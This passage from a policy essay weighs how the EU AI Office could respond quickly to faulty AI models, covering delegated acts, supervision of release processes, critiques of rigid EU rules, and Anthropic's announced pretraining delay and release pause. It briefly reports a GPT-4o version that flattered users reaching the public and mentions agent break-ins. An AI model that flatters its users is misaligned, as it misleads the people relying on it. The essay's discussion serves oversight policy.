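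Leaving the numbers to officials weakens democratic control, as Emborg acknowledges. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adjust some thresholds by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by lawmakers. Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This wait is reasonable for an annual revision but too long for an emergency.

### Should regulators supervise the process instead?

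A regulator could check how a company decides what to release instead of following each version. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for this kind of management-based regulation in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They would require companies to manage their own risks under a regulator's supervision, because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for a technology as varied and changeable as AI.

This is the best objection, because it suits a small office. OpenAI announced 27 changes in a year, and one inspection of its release process could improve all of them. An inspector who visited before April 2025 might have asked why OpenAI had no test for flattery, and whether testers with concerns could stop a launch.

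But this approach has limits. OpenAI followed a process with four kinds of checks for GPT-4o, and the faulty version still reached the public. From then on, only a change to that version could protect its users. Drug regulators both inspect factories and recall bad batches. With 36 people, the AI Office should probably spend most of its ordinary time on release processes and test individual versions mainly when an agreed trigger is met. Each incident would also provide evidence of whether the release process works.

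### Are the EU's rules too rigid?

*A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) criticises the EU for trying to anticipate AI's risks with a comprehensive set of rules, which left little room to adapt. American states, by contrast, legislate when a specific risk appears and can copy what works elsewhere. The University of Exeter's press release on the study, *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, describes the EU rules as a "rigidity trap". The rules took years to negotiate, and adjusting them has proved harder than repealing parts of them.

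The doubts about the Commission's interim power support this argument, since a more adaptable law would have avoided them. The Digital Omnibus is also consistent with it, because it mostly postponed duties.

However, the study's conclusion that American rules are easier to enforce draws on areas such as deepfakes, elections and content labelling, and it applies poorly to the agent break-ins. California took 128 days to sue OpenAI, and by early December no court had ordered the company to change anything. A flexible legal system helps only if somebody has the power to act quickly. The EU could get much of that flexibility without rewriting the Act, by agreeing with companies on access and triggers and revising them regularly.

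### Can companies restrain themselves?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improved. News reports sometimes confused the two measures. Separately, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

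According to Amodei, no incident prompted the training delay. The company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. The great advantage of voluntary action is that a company can stop because it is uneasy, whereas a regulator would need evidence, a legal basis and a response to the company's legal objections. The delay was also a real competitive sacrifice, since Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

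Outsiders can do little to check the announced pause in pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter if they were free to publish what they saw.

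A company can also reverse its safety decisions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge and released a powerful model it had earlier withheld, according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best standards are "woefully inadequate" (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). One company's pause also doesn't bind its competitors. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them (ABC News).

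The pause has a more basic limit when it comes to response time, because it keeps new models from the public but does nothing about a fault in a version that people already use. Amodei's essay also calls for legislation alongside the pause, covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

The Commission can make some company commitments binding, so it could ask Anthropic to commit to keeping its pause until the new filters pass an agreed test. If that commitment were made binding, Anthropic could no longer end the pause at will.
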